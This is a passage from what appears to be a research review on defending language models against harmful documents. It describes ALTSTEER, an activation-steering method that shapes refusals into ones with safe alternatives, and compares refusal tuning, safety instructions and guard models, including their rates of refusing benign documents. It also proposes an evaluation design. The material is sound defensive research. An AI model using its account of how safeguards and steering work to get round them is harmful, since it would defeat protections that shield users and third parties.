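Safe-completion training is also expensive, and users of a finished model can't easily add it. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tried to get a similar effect by steering a model's activations while it generates text. They used one direction for refusal and another for the difference between a bare refusal and one that includes a reason and a safe alternative. Steering starts only if the prompt's activations point towards refusal on average across the layers.

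The method then weakens the refusal direction and strengthens the alternatives direction as the answer grows. At token *i* of a maximum of *T*, it multiplies the starting strength for refusal by 1 − √(*i*/*T*) and the starting strength for alternatives by 1 + √(*i*/*T*). At a quarter of the maximum length, the strength for refusal has halved and the strength for alternatives has grown by half.

Kwon and colleagues report that this produced more refusals with safe alternatives in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, while keeping performance on benign requests. They also measure *leakage*, how often an answer that offers an alternative turns out to be unsafe, which would be useful for partial summaries too. But the method still aims for a refusal, so given the burglary manual, it should produce a politer and more informative refusal, not a summary with the methods removed. It also requires access to the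 model's internals.

### The missing comparison

No study appears to have compared any of these methods with refusal tuning on the same documents. Chu and colleagues came closest by testing a safety instruction and guard models on the same 94 texts. On unmixed texts, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful response rate was 0.277 with the instruction and at most 0.053 with any guard. They didn't try the instruction on mixed documents or train a model. Fu and colleagues trained models but tried neither an instruction nor a guard. The OpenAI study compared two kinds of training, but it used requests instead of documents.

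A proper comparison would use three copies of one chat model. One would be left unchanged, one trained to refuse harmful documents, and one trained to give safe partial answers to the same documents. Researchers would test the unchanged copy alone, with a safety instruction, and with a guard that screens whole documents or segments. They should also test both trained copies with and without the guard, since a developer can combine defences.

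Each version would then receive the same new documents, both harmful ones and benign lookalikes, at several lengths and with different amounts of harmless text around the harmful part. The tasks should include at least a tone label, a summary and a translation, because the methods' results are likely to differ most across these tasks. Reviewers would record whether the model did the task, what it left out, and whether the answer gave the user anything dangerous they didn't already have.

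A guard that blocks 90% of harmful documents and 10% of benign ones distinguishes the two almost equally as well as a refusal-tuned model that refuses 60% of harmful documents and 1% of benign ones (d′ is about 2.6 for both), even though the guard looks much more protective. Researchers should therefore compare the methods at the same rate of benign refusals, and repeat each training run several times to see how much of any remaining difference is due to chance.
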